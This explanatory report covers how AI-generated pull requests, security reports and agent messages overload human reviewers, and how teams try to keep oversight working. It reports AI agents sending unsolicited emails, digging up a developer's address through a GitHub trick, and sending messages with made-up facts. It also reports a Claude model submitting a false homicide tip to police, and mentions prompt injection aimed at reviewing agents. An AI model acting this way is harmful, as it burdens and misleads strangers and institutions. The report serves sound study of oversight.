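*Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes how reviewers fell behind at Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. Between June and October, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled.

One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. If each took half an hour to review, all 12 would take six hours. Several accounts submitted changes to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500 pull requests. Lamb thinks most of the people behind these accounts mean well. Someone who tells an agent to find and fix bugs in open-source projects may never see how much work this creates.

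The project also ran automatic tests on every contributor's changes. These tests used to start within a minute or two, but on some days in the autumn they took more than seven hours to start. Contributors who had written their changes by hand presumably had to wait too.

Before agents, opening a pull request took a lot of effort, which Lamb saw as evidence that the author cared about the project and deserved a careful reply. Now the author may have written only a short prompt. Reviewers can't easily tell a committed newcomer from someone who has sent similar changes to 20 other projects, so the newcomer may get less help.

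DataFusion made four changes:

- Contributors without permission to change the code directly may have only three pull requests open at a time, not counting drafts.
- The project asks agents to open pull requests only with meaningful human oversight, and closes others more quickly.
- Reviewers identify unusually prolific authors with a script, and close their pull requests more readily if they leave comments unanswered or paste in an agent's replies unedited.
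- Tests run in the contributors' own copies of the project, using their computing allowance.

The last change reduced the time for tests on the main project to minutes. But the number of open pull requests was still rising on 1 December, and Lamb doesn't expect that to change. One reason may be that a limit on each account can't cap the number of accounts. The queue might have grown faster without the new rules.

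Lamb also says that maintainers increasingly seem to approve changes because a coding agent has approved them, and that this makes the code worse. This is one experienced reviewer's impression, but overload could be expected to reduce human checking in this way. In response, Lamb now reviews approved changes before anyone merges them and asks for revisions much more often. In one case, a change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 and became easier to understand. Such reviews improve some changes, but they take more time, which the project already lacks.

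Other projects have longer queues. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on AI and software development, reports more than 2,500 open pull requests at OpenClaw, an open-source agent project. The essay warns that after a long wait many changes are too out of date to merge, and their authors may have lost interest. A reviewer who reaches such a change may waste time on it.

### curl's security reports

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). A team of seven assessed them. An assessment usually involved more than one person and could take from hours to several days.

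The project ran a bug bounty, which pays people who report genuine vulnerabilities. During 2025 it received a growing number of worthless AI-written reports. One example in Stenberg's talk blamed a function that did not exist and described a crash that never happened. LWN, a news site about open-source software, lists his attempts to stop these reports. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them publicly helped, but not enough. The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026.

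Report quality then improved sharply. By April, 15–16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, matching or exceeding the 2024 share, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). More of the remaining reports identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate.

Ending the bounty may have discouraged people from sending invented reports in the hope of being paid, but AI tools were also improving. People from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they had seen a similar trend, which suggests that better tools were an important cause. The number of reports rose after the payments stopped, so many senders must have had other motives, or found reporting so easy that they needed little reason to do it.

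Better reports also take longer to handle. A maintainer can reject a report about a function that doesn't exist after searching the code for it. For a plausible report, Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge how severe the fault is, fix it, work out when it first appeared and write a public advisory. The team also has to recognise duplicates, because several people may run the same AI tools on curl and report the same fault.

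By May, the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that he spent almost all his days on these reports and that his wife had, for the first time, raised concerns about his working hours. In his weekly report of 5 June 2026, he apologised for not merging more of the pending pull requests, because the security reports had kept him too busy to review them. Unrequested reports about existing code had therefore left him less time to check new code.

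The team refused all vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while". The break was a relief for the maintainers, but anyone who found a vulnerability that month had to wait until August to report it, as *curl summer of bliss* (2026) had announced.

Reports surged again in October 2026, to about ten a day over a weekend and the following days, according to Stenberg's weekly report of 24 October. The team had shrunk to six people, all in unpaid roles, although Stenberg and some others earn a living from related work (*The 2026 curl team*, Stenberg, 2026). At ten reports a day, each person would handle about 12 a week, compared with one every two weeks in September 2025. That rate may not have lasted, but even a short surge leaves a backlog for the team to clear.

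In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg rejects some people's advice to ignore AI-written reports. He says the reports are now typically accurate, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities would leave users at risk. Some maintainers also have customers who pay for secure releases. The project can't simply dismiss minor vulnerabilities either, because researchers can appeal and get another organisation to list them in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

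Since 26 October, the project has handled reports of low and medium severity in public and kept only the more serious ones private. Over 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) says the policy won't reduce the work per report but may let more people share it. The policy also gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix, a small risk that the maintainers accepted because they were overloaded.

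The quality of pull requests has not improved as clearly. Stenberg reported a steep rise in October in changes made partly with AI, often with long generated explanations. He suspected that some contributors did not understand what they were submitting. The project now limits each contributor to two open pull requests, whether or not they use AI.

A scan that curl had requested shows how much work even useful AI output can create. The project joined a free service from Anthropic that looks for vulnerabilities in important open-source software, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports the maintainers' verdicts:

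| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 were real problems, and 11 of those still needed attention on 18 November. The 11% confirmation rate cannot be compared directly with April's, because the project had since raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability. Many of the problems were ones that no user had ever encountered.

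The suggested fix for the finding that was completely wrong would have replaced correct code with code that had the reported vulnerability. A tired maintainer who trusted the scan because most of its other findings were real could have applied the fix and made curl less secure.

The maintainers had agreed to this work and can leave the programme, which Stenberg says they may consider if the findings remain so trivial. They can't opt out of reports from strangers in the same way. But Stenberg expects that someone else would have found many of the same faults and reported them separately, so leaving might not save much work.

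### Agents that write to strangers and institutions

Most of the people who sent reports to curl meant to contact the project, but in AI Village, a public experiment, agents choose whom to contact. The agents have their own computers and internet access and pursue open-ended goals. In December 2025, the organisers asked them to do random acts of kindness. With almost no further human help, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails of appreciation to developers and educators over five days, according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025).

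One of the thank-you emails went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. The blogger Simon Willison traced how Claude Opus 4.5, one of the agents, had found an email address for him: it added ".patch" to the web address of a change on GitHub, which reveals the email of the change's author. Few people would go to that trouble just to thank a stranger, but an agent can easily do it for every name on a list.

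Pike responded furiously. Adam Binksmith, the director of the organisation behind AI Village, acknowledged that Pike had had "a strong negative experience" but defended the experiment as a way to learn how agents behave, according to Gizmodo. The agents stopped after two other well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. The agents then wrote guidance about getting consent first and built an opt-in prototype.

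Time is a poor measure of what bothered Pike. Reading a thank-you note takes seconds, so the time lost was probably small, and an angry answer would count the same as any other reply under the reply formula from the email research.

Messages with false information can create more work for recipients. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a two-week period in which four Claude models in AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities, other non-governmental organisations and game journalists. Most contained factual errors or made-up information. A journalist who took one seriously would have had to check its claims before using them. Fewer than 300 may have arrived.

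The clearest case involving a public institution happened on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Nobody had wanted to contact the police, but the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was in the site's records, marked as spam, and had never reached the police.

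The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it. Ava Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened. If so, the company told the police within about 19 days of finding out, and most of the delay came from its failure to notice the mistake.

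The spam filter caught the tip, so detectives did not have to follow it up. If it had got through, they could have spent weeks on a false lead before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to correct.

The tip was not the only such mistake. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of behaviour it found, and says the known cases had minimal impact. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders cannot easily check how much work each case caused.

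### Agents, people using AI, and how common the problem is

These cases differ in how much a person was involved, and in how well anyone can tell:

| Case | Who or what sent the material | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI Village emails | Agents pursuing a goal that people had set | The experiment's own logs |
| Philadelphia tip | An agent in a company's test | Anthropic's account and the site's tip records |
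| curl security reports | Mostly people using AI, to varying degrees | Wording, length and near-identical duplicates |
| DataFusion pull requests | An unknown mixture of agents and people using them | The pace of submissions and unedited replies |

A recipient may be unable to tell a report that an agent sent by itself from one that a person pasted in without reading, and both take equally long to check. But the difference affects who could have prevented the work. Requiring an agent to get permission before it contacts anyone might have stopped the Philadelphia tip. It would do little to stop people who want to send hundreds of reports, because they would approve every one.

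The cases show how unrequested output can overwhelm experienced reviewers, but not how often it does. Maintainers with a heavy workload have more reason to write about it than those with a normal queue, and popular projects attract more submissions of every kind. Stenberg describes his survey of other projects as unscientific, and maintainers who had noticed no change had less reason to answer it.

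Other biases make the problem look smaller. The police did not know that they had received an agent's message, and other institutions could have similar messages in their spam folders or, worse, among the cases they are working on. An agency that relied on staff complaints would count only the messages that someone had recognised as an agent's.

The same gap between the sender's effort and the recipient's could arise wherever people can easily submit text that someone has to read, as in courts, ombudsmen's offices, public consultations, academic journals, grant bodies and customer service. A rise in submissions would not by itself show that agents were the cause. AI also helps people write complaints or applications that they had good reason to make but could not have written alone, and reading these is part of giving them a fair hearing.

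Many of these institutions have fewer ways to protect themselves than a software project does. curl could close for a month, but a court that did the same would delay the case of everyone waiting. Mistaken rejections can also do more harm. If DataFusion closes a good pull request, somebody can submit the improvement again, but if a police site's filter mistakes a genuine tip for an agent's message, detectives may never hear from the witness.

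## Ways to reduce the load and check that oversight still works

Developers have tried many ways of coping with the extra review, and Newman and colleagues asked more than 600 of them which had helped most. Each could name two measures from those they had used or seen used:

| Measure | Used or seen | Named as most helpful | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change first | 41% | 27% | 66% |
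| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% | 72% |
| Changes must be ready before review | 41% | 15% | 37% |
| Changes above a certain size are blocked | 18% | 11% | 61% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% | 35% |
| Training and sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% | 83% |

The second column is biased towards common measures, because people could name only those they knew. The last column corrects for this but is biased towards rare measures, since someone who knew only two had little choice. Self-review by authors scores well in both columns, and adding people or hours scores poorly. However, these results are opinions, and the survey did not measure whether reviewers missed fewer faults.

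### Approving a plan instead of each step

An agent can present its whole plan and ask for one decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes ACE, a research design that works this way, and notes that Cognition's Devin stops once for its plan and again for the finished pull request. Plan approval interrupts people less often. It also lets them judge how the steps combine, which matters because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it.

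There is little evidence on how to reduce the load and check that oversight still works. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, describes an earlier system called HULA that makes engineers approve a list of planned file changes before it writes any code. Engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated, but this doesn't show how carefully they read the plans. *Waypoint* also cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust.

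Preparing a good plan takes work too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes developers who prompt repeatedly, draft plans with the agent and supply partial solutions before handing over a task. They do this partly to make later checking easier.

Approving a plan also gives people fewer chances to notice a problem. Suppose a problem appears in four separate requests, and a user has a 14% chance of noticing it each time. If the chances are independent, the user has a 45% chance of catching it at least once, so approving a plan is safer only if the user catches more than 45% of such problems in plans. The chances are probably not independent, because someone who approves the first request by reflex may well approve the rest, so approving a plan may be safer even if the user catches somewhat fewer than 45%.

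A plan can fail as a safeguard because it lists the agent's intended steps but not which of them rest on guesses about the code. The agent may also depart from the plan, so *Waypoint* keeps the approved version and attaches evidence of what the agent did, which lets the developer compare the two. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a move towards combining plan review with other tools, such as flagging irreversible actions and letting people redirect an agent during a task. Making the agent stop separately before any irreversible action would protect users who had skimmed the plan.

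### Letting software pass routine changes

The largest published example of automatic approval comes from Meta, where the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe a system called RADAR that merges some changes without human review. A change from one of Meta's AI coding tools goes through these steps:

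1. RADAR checks the record of that type of task. Over the past 60 days it must have caused no production incidents and led to few reverts or rejections.
2. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code covered by financial reporting law.
3. A machine-learning model scores the risk. Trusted types of task qualify if the score is among the safest 50% of changes, and others if it is among the safest 20%.
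4. A language model reads the code. It must place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
5. The change merges after a delay, during which a person can still reject it.

Code changes that fail a step in RADAR's review go to a human reviewer. RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes, including some written by people, and merged 331,720. Developers reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate of other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common.

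These comparisons are weak evidence of whether RADAR reviews as well as a person, because RADAR selects changes that look safe. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents, so a change in that group is 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as one outside it, whoever reviews it. To measure what human review adds, Meta would have to send a random share of the eligible changes to people. The paper also says that loosening the risk threshold from the safest 25% to the safest 50% did not reduce safety, but it doesn't give incident rates before and after the change. It reports that RADAR cut the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% cut would bring the time to zero.

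Automatic approval can still improve oversight if people use the time it saves. Let e be the share of bad changes that the software passes, d₀ the reviewers' detection rate when they read everything, and d₁ their rate on what remains. They catch more bad changes in total only if

(1 − e)d₁ > d₀.

If reviewers used to catch 30% of bad changes and the software now approves a tenth of the bad changes, reviewers have to catch more than 33% of the rest to raise the total caught. That seems achievable, although people who saw fewer prompts in Yan's experiment did not catch more. If the software is also good at catching bad changes, like Anthropic's check that blocked 89% of planted commands, the total can rise even if people do no better.

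The main drawback is that people learn less about the code. Adams and colleagues consider this acceptable for now because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warn that the trade-off may become less favourable as it handles more. Safeguards can also loosen over time. One organisation within Meta has in effect switched off the risk threshold for automated changes and relies on the language model.

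### Limiting and checking what people submit

RADAR also limits how many changes each type of task can merge per day, with limits ranging from 10 to 2,000. These limits keep one source from filling the queue, but the total can still exceed what reviewers can read. If ten agents may each submit 20 changes a day, reviewers who can read 80 could receive 200. A team would do better to set the total based on what its reviewers can read, then divide it among the agents. To keep those reviewers busy 80% of the time, it could accept 64 changes a day.

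Limiting the number of changes makes good ones wait. An agent can also get around the limit by combining several changes into one, so the team needs to limit the size of each change too. Evidence that limits work is weak, and Apache DataFusion's queue kept growing despite its limit on open pull requests.

When authors check their changes, they remove faults before a colleague reads them. Suppose reviewers send back 40% of changes at each reading, and better checking by authors cuts this to 30%. The number of readings per 100 changes then falls from about 167 to 143. At half an hour per reading, reviewers save about 12 hours, so total work falls only if the author's check takes less than seven minutes per change. A longer check may still be worthwhile, because it gives work to the author, who decides how many changes to generate.

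This measure fails when authors only appear to check. One engineering manager whom Newman and colleagues interviewed asks authors to run an AI reviewer before submitting, then runs it again to see whether they did. Rerunning the tool shows whether somebody fixed the faults it finds, but not whether the author understands the change. Greiler argues in *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review* that reviewers need evidence of what the author understood, chose and verified, and that an agent-written summary or a ticked box is not enough.

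### Reading the riskiest changes first

A team that can't read every change can read the riskiest ones and a random sample of the rest. In Meta's example, if ten changes in 1,000 would cause incidents, the riskiest 100 include six of them, compared with about one in a random 100. In the simulations described earlier, sending people only some items also worked better than sending them everything.

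The other four dangerous changes are among the 900 that the team doesn't read, so it needs the random sample. If reviewers examine 300 of these changes and find no serious fault, the true rate is probably below 1% (the upper end of a 95% interval is about 3/300). This assumes that they would recognise a serious fault. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take a sample of about 30,000 changes, so sampling is a poor safeguard against rare disasters. A risk score based on past incidents may also miss new kinds of danger.

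### Rotation and more reviewers

If people check badly because they are tired or have grown used to an agent's requests, changing how they work may help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, splitting long or high-stakes oversight between several people, and moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. Unassisted work should also preserve the skills people need to judge an agent. The evidence comes from older research on attention and automation, and from practices such as limits on pilots' working hours.

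Rotation has a drawback in software because reviewers work best on code they know. Newman and colleagues asked how people managed their attention, and narrowing the part of the code they reviewed was among the most helpful methods. Rotating reviewers across the whole codebase would widen it. A team could instead rotate people who know the same code, or let each reviewer alternate between reviewing and writing.

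Extra reviewers shorten the queue, but they need time to learn the code, and they won't catch more problems if the firm uses them only to approve changes faster. Mitchell and colleagues also want firms to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny and to give oversight to people who don't benefit from an approval. Neither change is easy when the person overseeing the agent also uses it.

### The dispute over mandatory human review

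Some organisations no longer try to give people enough time to review code. Newman and colleagues quote a rule from the software company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans". They also cite guidelines that require human review of every change, from OWASP, a software security organisation, and Debian, which makes an operating system.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues against compulsory human review. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reading colleagues' changes. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines of code with errors that a person is unlikely to spot by reading. Reviewers approve the code because it looks right and the tests pass, so review delays changes while giving only the appearance of assurance. Monperrus would have independent agents review the code instead, with people stepping in when the agents were uncertain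 or the change was risky.

Anthropic's experiment supports part of this, but the evidence that agents review code better than people is less direct. Monperrus points out that agents can fix more than 80% of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. But those problems had already been reported, whereas a reviewer has to notice faults that nobody has mentioned. Monperrus accepts that, without a controlled comparison of people and agents, claims about which is better rest on "proxy evidence". Agents have improved quickly, so they might well do better than people in such a comparison.

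An agent reviewer may also miss the same faults as the agent that wrote the code. Monperrus suggests using several different models. If two reviewers each miss 10 faults in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about one, but if eight of the faults they miss are the same, those eight will remain. Attackers can also hide instructions in the code for the reviewing agent to follow, a problem that Monperrus says nobody has fully solved.

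Another weakness of the proposal is that the person who steps in would see a summary of what the agents agreed. If people approve plausible code without checking it, they may do the same with a plausible summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work from Google DeepMind on attacks that could use harmless-looking summaries to exploit automation bias.

Greiler, who trains companies in code review, argues that besides finding faults, human review provides accountable sign-off and keeps a team's understanding of its system up to date. A team that loses this understanding may not know how to repair the system safely when an agent fails. Greiler calls it "surrender" when people who still value review can no longer keep up with it.

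Monperrus replies that companies already let automatic tests block or allow a release without naming a person responsible for each decision. This is a good answer on accountability, as long as someone is responsible for choosing to trust the tests. This arrangement also seems fairer than blaming a reviewer who had no realistic chance of catching the fault.

The reply on understanding is weaker. Monperrus says agents can explain any part of the code on request, and that teams can hold design discussions and work in pairs. But developers have to know enough to ask the right question, and they learn nothing from explanations they don't read. One developer told Newman and colleagues that reviewing was their main way of understanding what was happening in the product, and hesitated to automate it for that reason. However, 62% of survey respondents said reviewing felt less like mentoring than before,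 and 19% disagreed, so compulsory review may already provide less of the benefit its defenders value.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. Greiler accepts that a team can drop review if it has deliberately and successfully replaced what review did. They disagree mainly about ordinary changes. Whether agents can take over reviewing those depends on what people catch that agents miss. A team that removes human review because the queue is long, without measuring this, doesn't know which problems it will now miss.

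### Warning signs

In August 2026 Mitchell and colleagues proposed several signs that a person's oversight may be weakening. Some draw on earlier research, though not research on people who oversee agents:

| Sign | Basis | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same | Studies of people making decisions with AI advice | Reviewers know the code better |
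| Reviews of complex work take no longer than reviews of simple work | The same studies | The complex work was mostly repetitive |
| Reviewers override the agent less over time, or less as work gets more complex | Research on clinicians' alerts | The agent has improved |
| Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise | The researchers' own proposal | The agent now provides it without being asked |

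Greiler describes an example of the second sign at Salesforce, where the volume of code rose by about 30% and pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review time for the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, and the company concluded that reviewers could no longer engage with every change. That is plausible, but automatic checks may also have taken over part of the work.

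These signs are most useful for deciding where to look more closely. If reviewers override an agent less often after an update, the agent may have improved, but that would be hard to square with a drop that occurs during the last hour of each shift. A firm also has to record reading time separately from time in the queue.

Weak oversight can affect the agent too. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if a company trains agents on users' approvals, tired users may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. They suggest tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseers tire, but this proposal is also untested.

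### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A test with planted errors, or seeded test, gives only an estimate of the detection rate. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%. With p = 0.8, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% interval,

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

gives a range of about 67% to 89%. The reviewers could be missing one error in nine or one in three.

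Noticing a decline takes many more errors. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each of two rounds needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

planted errors. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes a week and plants errors in 1% of them:

| Fall from 80% to | Errors needed in each round | Weeks per round |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80 | 8 |
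| 70% | 290 | 29 |
| 75% | 1,090 | 109 |

Two rounds of 50 would detect a fall to 70% only about one time in five. Even an unlimited second round would detect it less than half the time, because the first result is so uncertain. If the team instead tests against a fixed standard of 80%, it needs only one round of about 140. These figures assume that the errors are equally hard in each round and that one miss does not make another more likely.

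The results are even less reliable for individuals. If a reviewer catches eight errors out of ten, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 49% to 94%, so a ranking of staff by such scores would mostly reflect luck. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring of this kind is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge performance. They suggest using a missed error to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. A firm could also report results only for whole teams, and tell staff that tests will happen without saying when.

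Planting errors has side effects. Each planted error takes reviewers' time, and any they miss could reach customers unless the system blocks it, as Anthropic blocked the command in its experiment. Reviewers may get better at finding only the planted kind, as the image-search experiments suggested. Planted errors also make faults more common, so the test may overstate how many real faults reviewers catch. An outsider who planted errors in an open-source project without the maintainers' agreement would add to the unrequested work that maintainers already complain about.

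Monperrus proposes the same measure for agent reviewers. If a firm planted the same errors in work reviewed by people and by agents, it could see which errors only people caught, and therefore what it would lose by removing human review.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. An ordinary coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. According to Mitchell and colleagues, people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, and override, reverse or disregard it. They must also be able to intervene. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve every output.

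These rules do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in this year's amendment, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendment mostly delayed the rules and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

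Suppose an employer gives one person 400 decisions to check in an eight-hour day, which allows 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes ten minutes, the reviewer can properly check only 48 of them, or 12%. The reviewer would be unable to oversee most of what the system does, even with good training, a clear display and a button that stops it.

The provider might still comply with Article 14, because its duty is mainly to make effective oversight possible. Its case would be weaker if it had sold the system for use at that volume. The employer has a separate duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That support surely includes time to do the job, so a reviewer in name only probably would not satisfy the Act as a whole. But the Act sets no maximum caseload or minimum detection rate, and no court has yet applied these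 rules.

The requirement on automation bias may achieve little by itself. A provider could try to meet it with an on-screen warning, but earlier research found that instructions do not prevent the bias. A seeded test at the normal workload would be much better evidence that people can oversee the system effectively.
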